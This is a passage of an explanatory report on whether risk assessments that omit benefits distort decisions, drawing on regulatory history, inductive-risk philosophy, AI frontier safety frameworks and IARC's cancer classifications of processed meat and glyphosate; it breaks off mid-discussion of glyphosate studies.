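# Do risk-only assessments distort decisions about deploying dangerous AI capabilities?

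## What is a risk-only assessment, and what would it mean for one to distort a decision?

A risk-only assessment is a study that covers the harms a technology, substance or activity could cause and leaves out its benefits. Health agencies write such studies about chemicals. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish documents about the dangers of their own models, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, and use them when deciding what to release. Some people worry that readers who see only the harms will ban or delay things worth having. Others worry more that including the benefits helps interested parties downplay the harms. Both groups use terms that regulators of food, chemicals and machinery developed long before anyone applied them to AI.

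### Hazard, risk and the four steps

*Hazard vs. Risk*, an explainer from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), defines a hazard as something with the potential to harm you and risk as the likelihood that it does. Technical definitions of risk usually also include how severe the harm would be. Michigan State University illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with apple seeds, which are a hazard because they release cyanide when chewed. But people rarely eat enough of them to reach a harmful dose, so the risk is extremely low.

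The standard account of how to get from hazard to risk comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which specialists often call the Red Book. The Council is an arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. Congress had asked for the study after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and a committee under the public-health scholar Reuel Stallones split the work of assessment into four steps:

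- Hazard identification: assessors establish whether an agent can cause a given harm at all. Can apple seeds poison a person? They can.
- Dose-response assessment: they estimate how the chance of harm changes with the dose. How many chewed seeds would make an adult ill, and how many a small child?
- Exposure assessment: they measure or estimate how much people actually take in, how often, and which people. Most eaters throw the core away or swallow the odd seed whole.
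- Risk characterisation: they combine dose-response and exposure into an estimate of how much illness to expect, and state how uncertain it is.

All four steps belong to risk assessment. The committee used the term "risk management" for choosing what to do about the result. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the opening chapter of the National Academies report, describes managers as combining the risk findings with political, social, economic and engineering information. They must also make value judgments about how much risk is acceptable and what costs of control are reasonable. Putting a warning label on apples would be a management decision, and so would doing nothing because people like apples and apples are good for them. These benefits are not part of any of the four steps, even if they decide the outcome.

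The National Research Council separated assessment from management less strictly than later retellings suggest. It recommended "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two, but it advised against moving assessors into a separate organisation and wanted communication to run in both directions. It also recognised that assessment involves judgment. The largest animal study on record at the time used 24,000 animals to find the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%, but regulators often cared about smaller risks, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Several mathematical curves fitted the animal data about equally well but diverged widely at the low doses people actually encounter, so the choice of curve largely determined the risk estimate. The Council's committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the wider social and economic choices of management.

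The EPA, the US environmental regulator, built its framework for assessing and managing risks on the four steps and on the distinction between assessment and management.

### Three things that people call "risk-only"

Much of the argument about risk-only assessment runs together three things that can occur separately.

One kind of risk-only assessment is a hazard finding, in which the assessor stops after hazard identification and reports that an agent can cause a harm, without estimating how often it will. The best-known producer of such findings is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which classifies agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Strictly speaking, "risk-only" is the wrong name here, because such a finding leaves out the risk as well as the benefits.

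Another kind of risk-only assessment considers how likely and how severe the harms are, but not the benefits. One example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare. It acknowledges that general-purpose AI "can also deliver significant benefits" but explains that its subject is the risks, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. A minister who reads it still needs another source on the benefits.

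The last is a decision rule that directs someone to act on danger alone, regardless of benefits. The classic case is the Delaney clause in US food law, which barred additives found to cause cancer in people or animals. The National Research Council cited it as an example of Congress dictating which factors an agency may consider.

A hazard finding or risk report that omits benefits need not lead to a rule that ignores them. The same finding that a substance causes cancer in rats can lead to a ban under one statute and a warning label under another. The National Academies noted that an assessment might stop at hazard identification because an agency chooses to act without further analysis "for reasons of policy or statutory mandate". In that case the policy or statute excludes the benefits, and a fuller report would not change the decision. In other cases, a minister can weigh a risk report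 that omits benefits alongside an economic study. A busy official who has only the risk report may still treat it as the whole case, but whether officials do this is an empirical question.

### What counts as distortion

In this report, a risk-only assessment distorts a decision if the decision-maker, with the same values, would have decided differently given the information the assessment leaves out.

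Suppose an official can measure a system's benefit and harm on one scale, and releases the system whenever she expects the benefit to exceed the harm. A risk report gives her the expected harm, H, but no estimate of the benefit, so she relies on her own guess, G. She releases the system if G is greater than H, whereas if she had the best available estimate of the benefit, B, she would release it if B were greater than H. The omission therefore changes her decision only when H lies between G and B.

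When an assessment omits benefits, a decision-maker has to guess them. If the harm is 50 and she guesses a benefit of 20 when the best estimate is 80, she withholds something she would have wanted to release had she known that estimate, and the public forgoes a net benefit of 30. Critics of risk-only assessment have this case in mind. But the omission can also lead to too little caution. If she has absorbed the developer's advertising and guesses 80 when the best estimate is 20, she releases something she would have wanted to stop. If she guesses 70 when the best estimate is 80, she still decides correctly. The omission matters in close calls and for readers whose guesses are poor. It matters little to readers who already know the benefits well, as a company's own executives may, and not at all when the harm is so large that no plausible benefit could outweigh it.

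Deployment decisions are seldom a plain yes or no. A developer can release a model to vetted users first or limit what it will do, and then even a modest error about the benefits may change how strict the limits are. The same test applies to these decisions, and also to hazard findings, where the reader has to guess the likelihood of harm as well as the benefits.

If an official learns everything about the benefits and still refuses because she gives great weight to rare catastrophes, her critics may disagree with her values, but they have no evidence that her decision was distorted. A decision can also be bad without being distorted, for instance when the benefit and risk estimates are both wrong. Distortion can't be observed directly, because nobody can watch the same person make the same decision both with and without the information. Evidence has to come from experiments that give different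 people different information, or from comparisons between institutions, and neither reproduces the benchmark exactly.

### The AI terms

A dangerous capability is an AI system's skill, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid's computers, that could substantially help cause severe harm. Many of these skills are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop new pharmaceuticals and might also help terrorists develop new toxins.

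Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, describes current approaches to hazards in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) as focusing squarely on capabilities. In the 1983 terms, a test showing that a model can write working attack code is close to hazard identification. Estimating the risk also requires facts about the world outside the model: how many people would misuse it, how able and willing they are, and how well prepared their targets are.

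A capability threshold is a level of skill, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or restricts release. A risk threshold instead states directly what likelihood and severity of harm are unacceptable. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds because evaluators can test what a model can do far more reliably than they can estimate what harm will follow. But capability is only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting these thresholds seemed to look mostly at whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and much less at how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026)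 identifies much the same weakness. A release decision based on a capability threshold can therefore leave out the likelihood of harm, just as a hazard finding does.

Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. These frameworks usually commit the developer to specific measures if a model reaches a threshold. The measures range from restricting access to pausing development, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November 2025 update in the same series as Bengio's survey. It counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, and found that the frameworks lacked clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable. For example, OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts a harm as severe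 if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The evaluation gave this definition only partial credit because OpenAI had not explicitly tied its capability thresholds to it.

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond a stated baseline, such as the models and tools people already have. The idea matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If such a model only reproduces what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, it adds minimal risk, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The result depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues list several that developers use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. When each company compares its new model with a rival's latest, every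 release can show a small marginal risk while the total risk keeps rising. Marginal risk also measures only harm. Anyone who uses it to argue for release should apply the same baseline to the benefits, since a model that adds little danger because equivalents exist may add little good for the same reason.

### Where benefits can come in

Benefits can enter a decision at several points, some of them well before anyone writes a list of pros and cons.

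They can enter through the scope, when somebody decides what the assessors will study. The choice of standard can also affect the scope. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and so includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Two assessors could each follow one of these standards faithfully and produce reports that cover different things.

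Benefits can enter a risk-only assessment through the threshold for acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues exclude benefits from their definition of risk but treat them as "the key consideration when choosing what level of risk is acceptable". The British nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, a common approach is to require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain. A report that compares a plant with limits like these may leave out the value of electricity, even though that value may have helped to set the limits.

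The evidence bar, meaning how strong the signs of danger must be before they count, is easier to overlook. A higher bar lets through more things that are dangerous, while a lower one restricts more things that are harmless and loses whatever good they would have done. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a low bar, since the companies acted without proof of danger. A low bar is easier to defend when the safeguards take little away from users than when the only remedy is to withhold the model.

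Weighing benefits is most familiar at the last stage, the final decision. In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised that where there was a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Formal cost-benefit analysis can help here, though Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, where many of the harms are hard to measure. The person deciding also needs to know whether benefits were already used to justify a looser risk threshold, because weighing them again would count them twice. Benefits could also be left out entirely if the people responsible for each stage leave them to another stage.

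## Why keep the finding of danger apart from the weighing of benefits?

An agency could ask one team to study a product's dangers and benefits together and recommend what to do. The usual alternative is to have scientists establish the danger and leave the benefits to somebody else. People defend this separation with at least five arguments. Some are reasons for separate authors, and others are reasons for separate documents or steps.

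### Protecting findings from people who profit

1. A company that wants to sell a product, or an official who wants to approve it, gains if the danger looks small.
2. Estimates of danger involve judgments that the evidence doesn't settle, so an assessor can shade them without stating anything false.
3. Assessors who also weigh the benefits know which answer would let the product through.
4. Therefore assessors should establish the danger under their own scientific rules, apart from any weighing of benefits.

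The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008), a review of how the EPA assesses risk, says that protecting assessors from policy-makers and other interested parties was perhaps the 1983 committee's most important concern. But it points out that keeping assessors ignorant of the choices ahead protects them poorly, because a manager can still order them to "make the risk look smaller". The review recommended other safeguards: clear roles against which the agency judges its staff, openness about assumptions, a written record of each stage, and outside reviewers who examine some decisions every year and publish what they find. The need to protect assessors is therefore a stronger reason to make them independent of the promoter than to keep them ignorant of the benefits.

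### Leaving value choices to accountable bodies

1. Governments base decisions on scientific findings.
2. If experts build their own views of what is worth risking into those findings, their views shape policy.
3. Voters didn't choose the experts and can't remove them.
4. In a democracy, accountable institutions should set collective goals.
5. Therefore experts should keep such views out of their findings.

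Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) makes this argument and a parallel one about personal autonomy, that people can't live by their own values if the facts they rely on are mixed with someone else's values. The National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) adds that neither expertise nor analysis can settle value questions, such as whether a 30% lifetime cancer risk to one person is worse than a 15% risk to two people, or whether a wetland matters more than ten jobs.

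Leaving out benefits doesn't remove the experts' values, because somebody still has to choose what to study. Chester, a largely poor and African American city in Pennsylvania, already had two oil refineries and a trash incinerator when a company proposed a plant to decontaminate soil. The state's environmental agency planned to estimate the additional health risk from the plant. Community representatives replied that the city already bore more than its share of pollution, and the EPA's regional office agreed to study the combined risk instead. Neither study would have covered benefits, but choosing between them was still a moral decision. *Understanding Risk* uses the case to show how the framing of a problem can leave out fairness.

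The democratic argument is also weaker when a company decides whether to release its own AI model, because executives then weigh the benefits against the dangers instead of experts, and voters can't remove executives either.

### Reusing one finding for many decisions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagined a laboratory that tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to know whether to give the vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian whether to give it to a pet monkey. The same probability that the batch is clean may be high enough for the monkey and too low for the child. If the laboratory simply declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will mislead one of them. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the veterinarian would then throw away vaccine that was good enough. The argument generalises:

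1. Different people use one finding for different decisions.
2. The benefits at stake and the costs of error vary between those decisions.
3. A verdict that weighs them for one decision will be wrong for some of the others.
4. Therefore scientists should report the evidence and let each user do the weighing.

*Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, which uses research on neonicotinoid insecticides as its case, reaches the related conclusion that scientists should keep moral and political values out of what they tell the general public.

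However, a finding written for all readers may not help any of them much. In 1994 the EPA finished a $6 million, 2,000-page reassessment of dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant, which drew on research that had cost an estimated $1 billion. An official deciding whether to permit a waste incinerator also has to consider many other chemicals, and harms besides cancer. As *Understanding Risk* observes, even a dioxin estimate that all scientists accepted would have provided only part of what such an official needed.

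Jeffrey's argument also counts against a common kind of risk-only assessment, which gives only a yes-or-no verdict on whether a hazard exists. That verdict applies the same standard of proof for everyone who uses the assessment. The argument supports reporting probabilities instead.

### Correcting for a promoter who advertises the benefits

1. Promoters have the money and the motive to publicise benefits, and little reason to publicise dangers.
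2. Decision-makers therefore start with too high a view of the benefits and too low a view of the harm.
3. A report that gives both sides equal space leaves much of this tilt in place.
4. Therefore independent assessors should concentrate on the harm.

A risk-only report can correct an official's estimate of the harm, but not an exaggerated estimate of the benefit. Suppose the harm is 50 and the benefit 20 on the same scale, and advertising has led an official to expect a harm of 10 and a benefit of 40. Once she reads that the harm is 50, she rightly refuses the product. But the same report would not stop the official in the earlier example, who expected a benefit of 80 because of advertising. She needed an independent estimate of the benefit. A risk-only report can also make an official too cautious when nobody promotes the benefit, as with an old medicine that any firm may make and none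 has much reason to advertise.

Whether a risk-only report restores balance thus depends on what other information the official has. *Understanding Risk* makes a similar point about research as a whole. Studies of what environmental rules cost tend to help opponents of regulation, while studies of unregulated dangers tend to help its supporters. Both kinds are legitimate, but too much of either produces a biased understanding.

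### Refusing to trade severe risks to some for gains to others

1. The benefits of a dangerous product often go to its maker and customers, while severe harm may fall on people who gain nothing and never agreed to the risk.
2. A larger gain to one group doesn't make it right to impose severe harm on another.
3. So when the risk to outsiders is severe, benefits can't justify release.
4. Therefore assessors may leave the benefits out, since nothing depends on them.

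Many people find the second premise convincing, at least for deaths on a large scale. But withholding a product can also expose people to severe harm. In 1992 and 1993 the EPA brought interested groups together to negotiate limits on the by-products of chlorine and other disinfectants in drinking water. The negotiators soon found they knew too little about the microbes in untreated water to judge what risk would remain if suppliers disinfected differently. A report on the by-products alone would have counted the prevention of infections as a benefit of chlorine, and so left it out. Someone who objects to severe harm to outsiders should want to know about those infections too.

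The last step of the argument is also weak. A decision-maker can refuse to trade lives for profits even if the report lists the profits. She needs some account of the benefits to see whether the people who gain are the ones who bear the risk.

### How sure must an assessor be?

All five arguments assume that an assessor can establish a danger without weighing anything. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this is impossible in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis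 "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel.

A little algebra shows where the benefits come in. Let p be the probability that a product is dangerous. If an assessor declares a danger and the product is harmless, the false alarm costs F, which consists largely of the benefits people lose when somebody restricts the product. If she declares no danger and the product is dangerous, the miss costs M. Correct calls cost nothing extra. Then:

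- the expected cost of declaring a danger is (1 − p) × F;
- the expected cost of not declaring one is p × M.

She should declare a danger when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, or

p > F / (F + M).

If missing a real danger does 99 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the assessor's threshold for declaring a danger is a probability of 1/100, or 1%. If the product is worth more, so that a false alarm does 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to 10/109, or about 9%, even though the evidence about the danger is the same.

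The example holds M fixed at 99 for simplicity. In practice, benefits may lower M too, since people can enjoy a product while it harms them or others. If the gross harm is 100 and the benefit is 10, the net harm from a miss is 90, and the bar is 10%.

An assessor who gave no weight to false alarms would have F = 0 and a bar of zero, so she would have to declare a danger wherever she couldn't rule one out. Anyone who asks for more evidence than that has given false alarms some weight, whether or not she has thought about benefits. F is small for a mild safeguard and much larger for a ban, so a low bar suits the safeguard better. An assessor who doesn't know how officials will respond to her finding therefore can't work out the right bar.

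Scientists seldom calculate a threshold for evidence this way. Toxicologists commonly use a significance level of 5%, which means a harmless substance has a 5% chance of failing the test. (This is different from a 5% probability that the substance is dangerous.) They use the same level for a trivial colouring as for a vital medicine, so it can't reflect how much harm false alarms and misses would do in each case. According to *Understanding Risk*, the usual starting assumption of no effect puts the greater burden of proof on those who would restrict an activity.

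### Judgments inside the laboratory

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument from the final conclusion to the work leading up to it. Her main example was a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists fed dioxin to rats for two years. Regulators in several countries relied on the study.

The choice of significance level was one place where values could enter, since a stricter level gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

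Another was the reading of the slides. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rat livers in 1978, in 1980 for the EPA and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and got a different tumour count each time. In 1990 seven experts used a new classification meant to make matters clearer, but they still disagreed and settled the count by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading. A pathologist will tend to understate the danger by calling every borderline growth harmless, or overstate it by calling every one cancer. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally spread such errors evenly across the groups. It couldn't do so here, because visible poisoning gave away the livers from the two higher-dose groups, which had most of the borderline cases.

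Scientists then had to choose a model for low doses. The lowest dose produced no significant increase in tumours, so dioxin might be harmless below some threshold. But with 50 rats in a group, the study couldn't have detected a 1% increase in cancer, which would matter greatly across a population of millions. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than those in the United States and other countries that did not assume one.

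In Douglas's account, scientists can use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but never as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be safe, for example, is no reason to think that it is. Where a mistake would have no foreseeable effect outside the research, as in some work on atom beams, moral values needn't play any role.

### Could assessors report the evidence without a verdict?

Jeffrey answered Rudner that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and let the physician and the veterinarian each decide whether the probability is high enough to act on. Rudner had already argued that to report a probability of 9%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is 9%, and so must have decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either,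 but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his picture bears little resemblance to ordinary science, where textbooks on electrodynamics print Maxwell's equations without a probability.

Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, gives a new defence of Jeffrey. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, argues that the problem doesn't refute value-freedom for an idealised scientist who reasons perfectly with probabilities. That may be right, but real scientists don't reason perfectly, and they sometimes have to vote on how to classify a liver slide.

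Betz's proposal is more practical because it doesn't require a probability for everything. Scientists can report a range, give the results under each model, or state only that an outcome is possible. If they keep weakening a claim, they eventually reach one as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose guidance for authors distinguishes six states of knowledge, from processes that scientists barely understand to quantities for which they can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a different kind of statement for each.

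Douglas has objected that even a statement of uncertainty involves a judgment that it is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can hedge until no practically relevant doubt remains. But hedging can make a report less useful. A fully hedged report on dioxin might give an official two possible values for the acceptable level, a hundredfold apart, which is honest but may not help her much. The scientists still have to decide how much usefulness to give up to avoid error. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that scientific work involves trade-offs of this general kind that no formal method can resolve. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that science advisers can't avoid value judgments, for practical reasons. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, which answers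 Betz, contends that even the IPCC has to "translate" claims.

Jeffrey and Betz still show that assessors can leave much more of the weighing to officials than they do when they issue a bare verdict. An official who receives p can set her own threshold, and if she also receives the results under both dioxin models, she can see how much depends on the choice of model. Assessors will have to make some judgments themselves, because they can't report every borderline slide in every possible way. Such reports may or may not lead to better decisions. Betz notes that some critics think value-free advice makes decisions worse but offer little detailed evidence, and he calls for research on the question.

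### From danger first to options first

Official thinking in the United States moved away from strict separation for a different reason: assessors kept producing careful answers to questions that decision-makers weren't asking. *Understanding Risk* (1996) distinguished between getting the science right and "getting the right science". For example, the US government spent billions of dollars studying whether a permanent nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada might leak. Regulators had judged surface storage acceptably safe well into the next century, but nobody had comprehensively compared the two options. The report recommended that officials, scientists and affected citizens decide together what to analyse, and revisit that decision as results came in. It still supported distinguishing assessment from management as a protection against political pressure, but argued that too strict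 a separation had produced an "unworkably narrow view" of what a description of risk should contain.

*Science and Decisions* proposed a procedure for the EPA based on this criticism. Officials and other interested parties would first list the options for dealing with a problem, usually including doing nothing. Assessors would then estimate the risk under present conditions and under each option. Finally, managers would choose an option using information about costs and feasibility as well as risk. Assessors would know the options, but managers' preferences were "in no way" to influence the results.

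This was a limited step towards weighing benefits, because the review defined "benefits" as the changes in health and the environment that an intervention causes. A product's usefulness to its users is considered mainly in other analyses, for instance when its loss is counted as a cost of a ban, or when officials ask how else people could meet the same need.

Adam Finkel, a risk analyst who had served on the committee, extended the idea in 2011 and called it solution-focused risk assessment. He argued that assessors should start by asking how good the available solutions are, because starting with how bad the problem is leads to endless analysis. Assessors who compare solutions can stop once further study wouldn't change the choice, and they are more likely to notice when a solution creates a new danger. After US workplace regulators restricted the solvent methylene chloride in 1997, manufacturers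 promoted an unregulated substitute, 1-bromopropane, which damages nerves and causes cancer in animals. An accurate report on methylene chloride alone would not have revealed the substitute's dangers. *Exploring the 'solution space' is key* describes how European researchers have since applied the approach to chemical pollution of rivers and lakes.

When an assessment starts from a list of options, whoever writes the list can leave out the option they dislike, and assessing many options takes work. *Science and Decisions* acknowledged both problems but replied that managers can already rig the choice by asking about a single preselected plan. It wanted the EPA to respond in writing to every option anyone suggested. The procedure also begins only after some sign of harm has reached the agency, which is a more serious limit for new technologies. A developer with an untested AI model has to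 look for such signs, and that search is hazard identification whichever procedure the developer follows.

### Which kinds of separation survive?

The case for separation is strongest when it means having different people assess the risks and the benefits. Even if assessors can't avoid every value judgment, it matters whether the person making the borderline calls will profit from one answer. The European Union, for instance, has one committee assess the risks of chemicals and another assess the socio-economic effects of restricting them. The two groups can talk to each other, and they need to assess the same list of options so that the decision-maker can combine their reports.

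The case for separate documents is more conditional. A finding of danger that stands alone is easier to reuse and harder for a promoter to obscure by emphasising benefits. But it helps with a particular decision only if the reader also gets the assessment of benefits in time to use it. Arguments about how to organise scientific work cannot justify a firm rule that excludes benefits from the decision. Defenders of such a rule have to rely on the moral claim about imposing severe risks on others.

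The finding of danger cannot be completed before anyone considers benefits, because the evidence bar depends on F, and somebody has to consider forgone benefits to set it. But estimating how likely a danger is can still be kept separate from deciding how likely is too likely. For example, an AI developer could decide before testing a model how strong the signs of danger must be to trigger each restriction, and publish the reasons. People with no stake in the release could then run the tests and report their probabilities, including any results that depend on a disputed reading. If the developer's executives wanted a higher bar after seeing those results, they would have to raise it openly.

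## What happened when IARC classified cancer hazards without weighing exposure or benefits?

IARC, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), has published hazard findings for more than fifty years and left others to assess the size of the risk and any benefits. Regulators, courts and newspapers use these findings. Three of them, on processed meat, a weedkiller and a sweetener, caused different kinds of problems.

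### How a working group chooses a class

IARC calls anything it studies an "agent", whether it is a chemical, a virus, a food or an occupation such as painting. Outside advisers recommend agents that people encounter and that some evidence already links to cancer. A working group of experts then reviews the research and meets in Lyon for about eight days to agree on a class. Under IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the rulebook for these meetings, experts with a conflict of interest may attend as "invited specialists", but they can't write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation.

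The group grades three kinds of evidence:

- Studies of people: the evidence is "sufficient" if the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. (Confounding means that something else explains the link, for instance if farmers who spray one weedkiller also handle a more dangerous chemical.) It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but the group can't rule out those other explanations.
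- Studies of animals: the evidence is usually sufficient if the agent causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species.
- Studies of mechanisms: the group asks whether the agent behaves as known carcinogens do, for example by damaging DNA. The evidence is "strong" if several different kinds of experiment agree.

The grades then determine which of four groups the agent belongs to. The agent counts in the table come from ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026).

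| Group | Meaning | Usual route into the group | Agents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people | 135 | Processed meat |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of these: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve people or human cells | 98 | Glyphosate |
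| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of the three | 329 | Aspartame |
| 3 | Not classifiable | None of the above | 498 | Saccharin |

A working group can also put an agent in 2A because it closely resembles one that is already in Group 1 or 2A.

The groups rank agents by the strength of the evidence, not by potency (how much cancer a given dose causes). According to IARC, "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative meaning, so 2A doesn't mean that a person who uses the agent will probably get cancer. Cancer Research UK (2024) compares the system to one that puts banana skins and cars in the same category because both definitely cause accidents.

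Agents often end up in Group 3 because nobody has done enough research on them, so the classification doesn't mean that an agent is safe. IARC used to have a Group 4 for agents that probably don't cause cancer, but has dropped it. If a well-studied agent shows no sign of causing cancer, the working group can now only put it in Group 3 and add a sentence saying so.

IARC working groups describe how people are exposed to an agent, but they don't move it to a lower group because exposure is low. IARC's reason is that low exposures may affect very many people, and that in many populations nobody has measured them. The working groups don't consider benefits at any stage.

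IARC has sometimes encouraged readers to mistake a hazard for a risk. Its reports identified hazards, but the title of the series referred to "carcinogenic risks" until 2019, four years after IARC published its findings on meat and glyphosate. The current rulebook makes no policy recommendations, but it states that finding a hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", either directly or after a risk assessment. IARC therefore allows for officials to go straight from a classification to a restriction.

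### Processed meat: strong evidence of a small risk

In October 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1 because it causes cancer of the colon and rectum. WHO's *Cancer* (2015) defines processed meat as meat salted, cured, fermented, smoked or otherwise treated to improve its flavour or preserve it. In its announcement, carried by the Union for International Cancer Control, IARC said that every 50 grams eaten daily, roughly two rashers of bacon, increases the risk by 18%.

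An 18% increase is easy to misread as an 18% chance of getting cancer. To find the actual chance, one needs to know how common the disease is. UICC starts from Australians who live to 85, of whom 8.2% get bowel cancer, and supposes that a quarter of the population eats 50 grams of processed meat a day. Suppose also that everyone else eats none, and let r be their lifetime risk. The daily eaters' risk is then 1.18r, and the average for the whole population is

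0.75 × r + 0.25 × 1.18r = 1.045r = 8.2%.

So r is about 7.85%, and the daily eaters' risk is about 9.26%. Among 1,000 people who eat this much for life, processed meat would cause about 14 extra cases.

The true figure could be higher. The University of Oxford's *Even moderate red and processed meat eaters at risk of bowel cancer* describes a 2019 British study in which risk rose by 20% with every 25 grams of processed meat a day. If each 25 grams multiplies the risk by the same amount, 50 grams would raise it by 44%. The calculation above would then give about 32 extra cases per 1,000, more than twice as many. Processed meat would be in Group 1 under either estimate.

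IARC puts both processed meat and smoking in Group 1, but smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer about twentyfold. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic* cites estimates that attribute about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to eating a lot of processed meat, and a million to tobacco. Yet The Independent's *Processed meat and cancer link* described processed meats as "in the same risk category as asbestos, alcohol, arsenic and tobacco", although Group 1 is a category of hazard, not risk.

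The head of IARC's classification programme said in the announcement that the risk to any one person "remains small". IARC elsewhere compared it with the risk of lung cancer from passive smoking, and The Independent's article gave the 18% figure. Some of the confusion therefore arose even though information about the size of the risk was available, because the category's name was simpler and more alarming than the number.

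Leaving out the benefits probably mattered less here. People who eat bacon know how much they enjoy it and what it costs. Few would have known whether their daily portion added 1 percentage point to their lifetime risk or 20. If some people gave up bacon because of the announcement but would have kept eating it had they understood the numbers, the announcement distorted their decisions by leaving them with a wrong idea of the risk.

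### Glyphosate: experts disagree about the hazard

Glyphosate is the weedkiller that Monsanto, now part of Bayer, sold as Roundup. In March 2015 an IARC working group of 17 experts put it in Group 2A. The group found limited evidence that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, in people. It found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals and strong evidence of two mechanisms, one of them damage to DNA.

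Other official bodies soon reached conclusions that seemed to contradict IARC's. Boobis, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded*, quote three of them:

- EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, concluded in 2015 that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans".
- The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues, a panel that WHO runs with the UN's food and agriculture agency, concluded in 2016 that it was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans from exposure through the diet".
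- The EPA proposed in 2016 that it was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at the doses relevant to its risk assessment.

People often explain the disagreement over glyphosate by saying that IARC assessed the hazard while everyone else assessed the risk, but this is only partly right. It fits the joint meeting, which considered only what people eat. Glyphosate could cause cancer in people who spray it for decades and still be harmless as a residue on bread. It partly fits the EPA, which limited its conclusion to certain doses. It doesn't fit EFSA, which also assessed whether glyphosate was a hazard and reached the opposite conclusion from IARC.

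The experts disagreed about which human studies to trust. IARC's group gave weight to case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. One pooled analysis of U.S. case-control studies included 650 people with lymphoma. The German agency that prepared EFSA's assessment rated the case-control studies unreliable and gave more weight to a large study that followed pesticide users over time and found no clear increase in lymphoma. However, that study included only 92 people with lymphoma, and its typical follow-up of under seven years may have been too short for a slow-growing cancer to appear.

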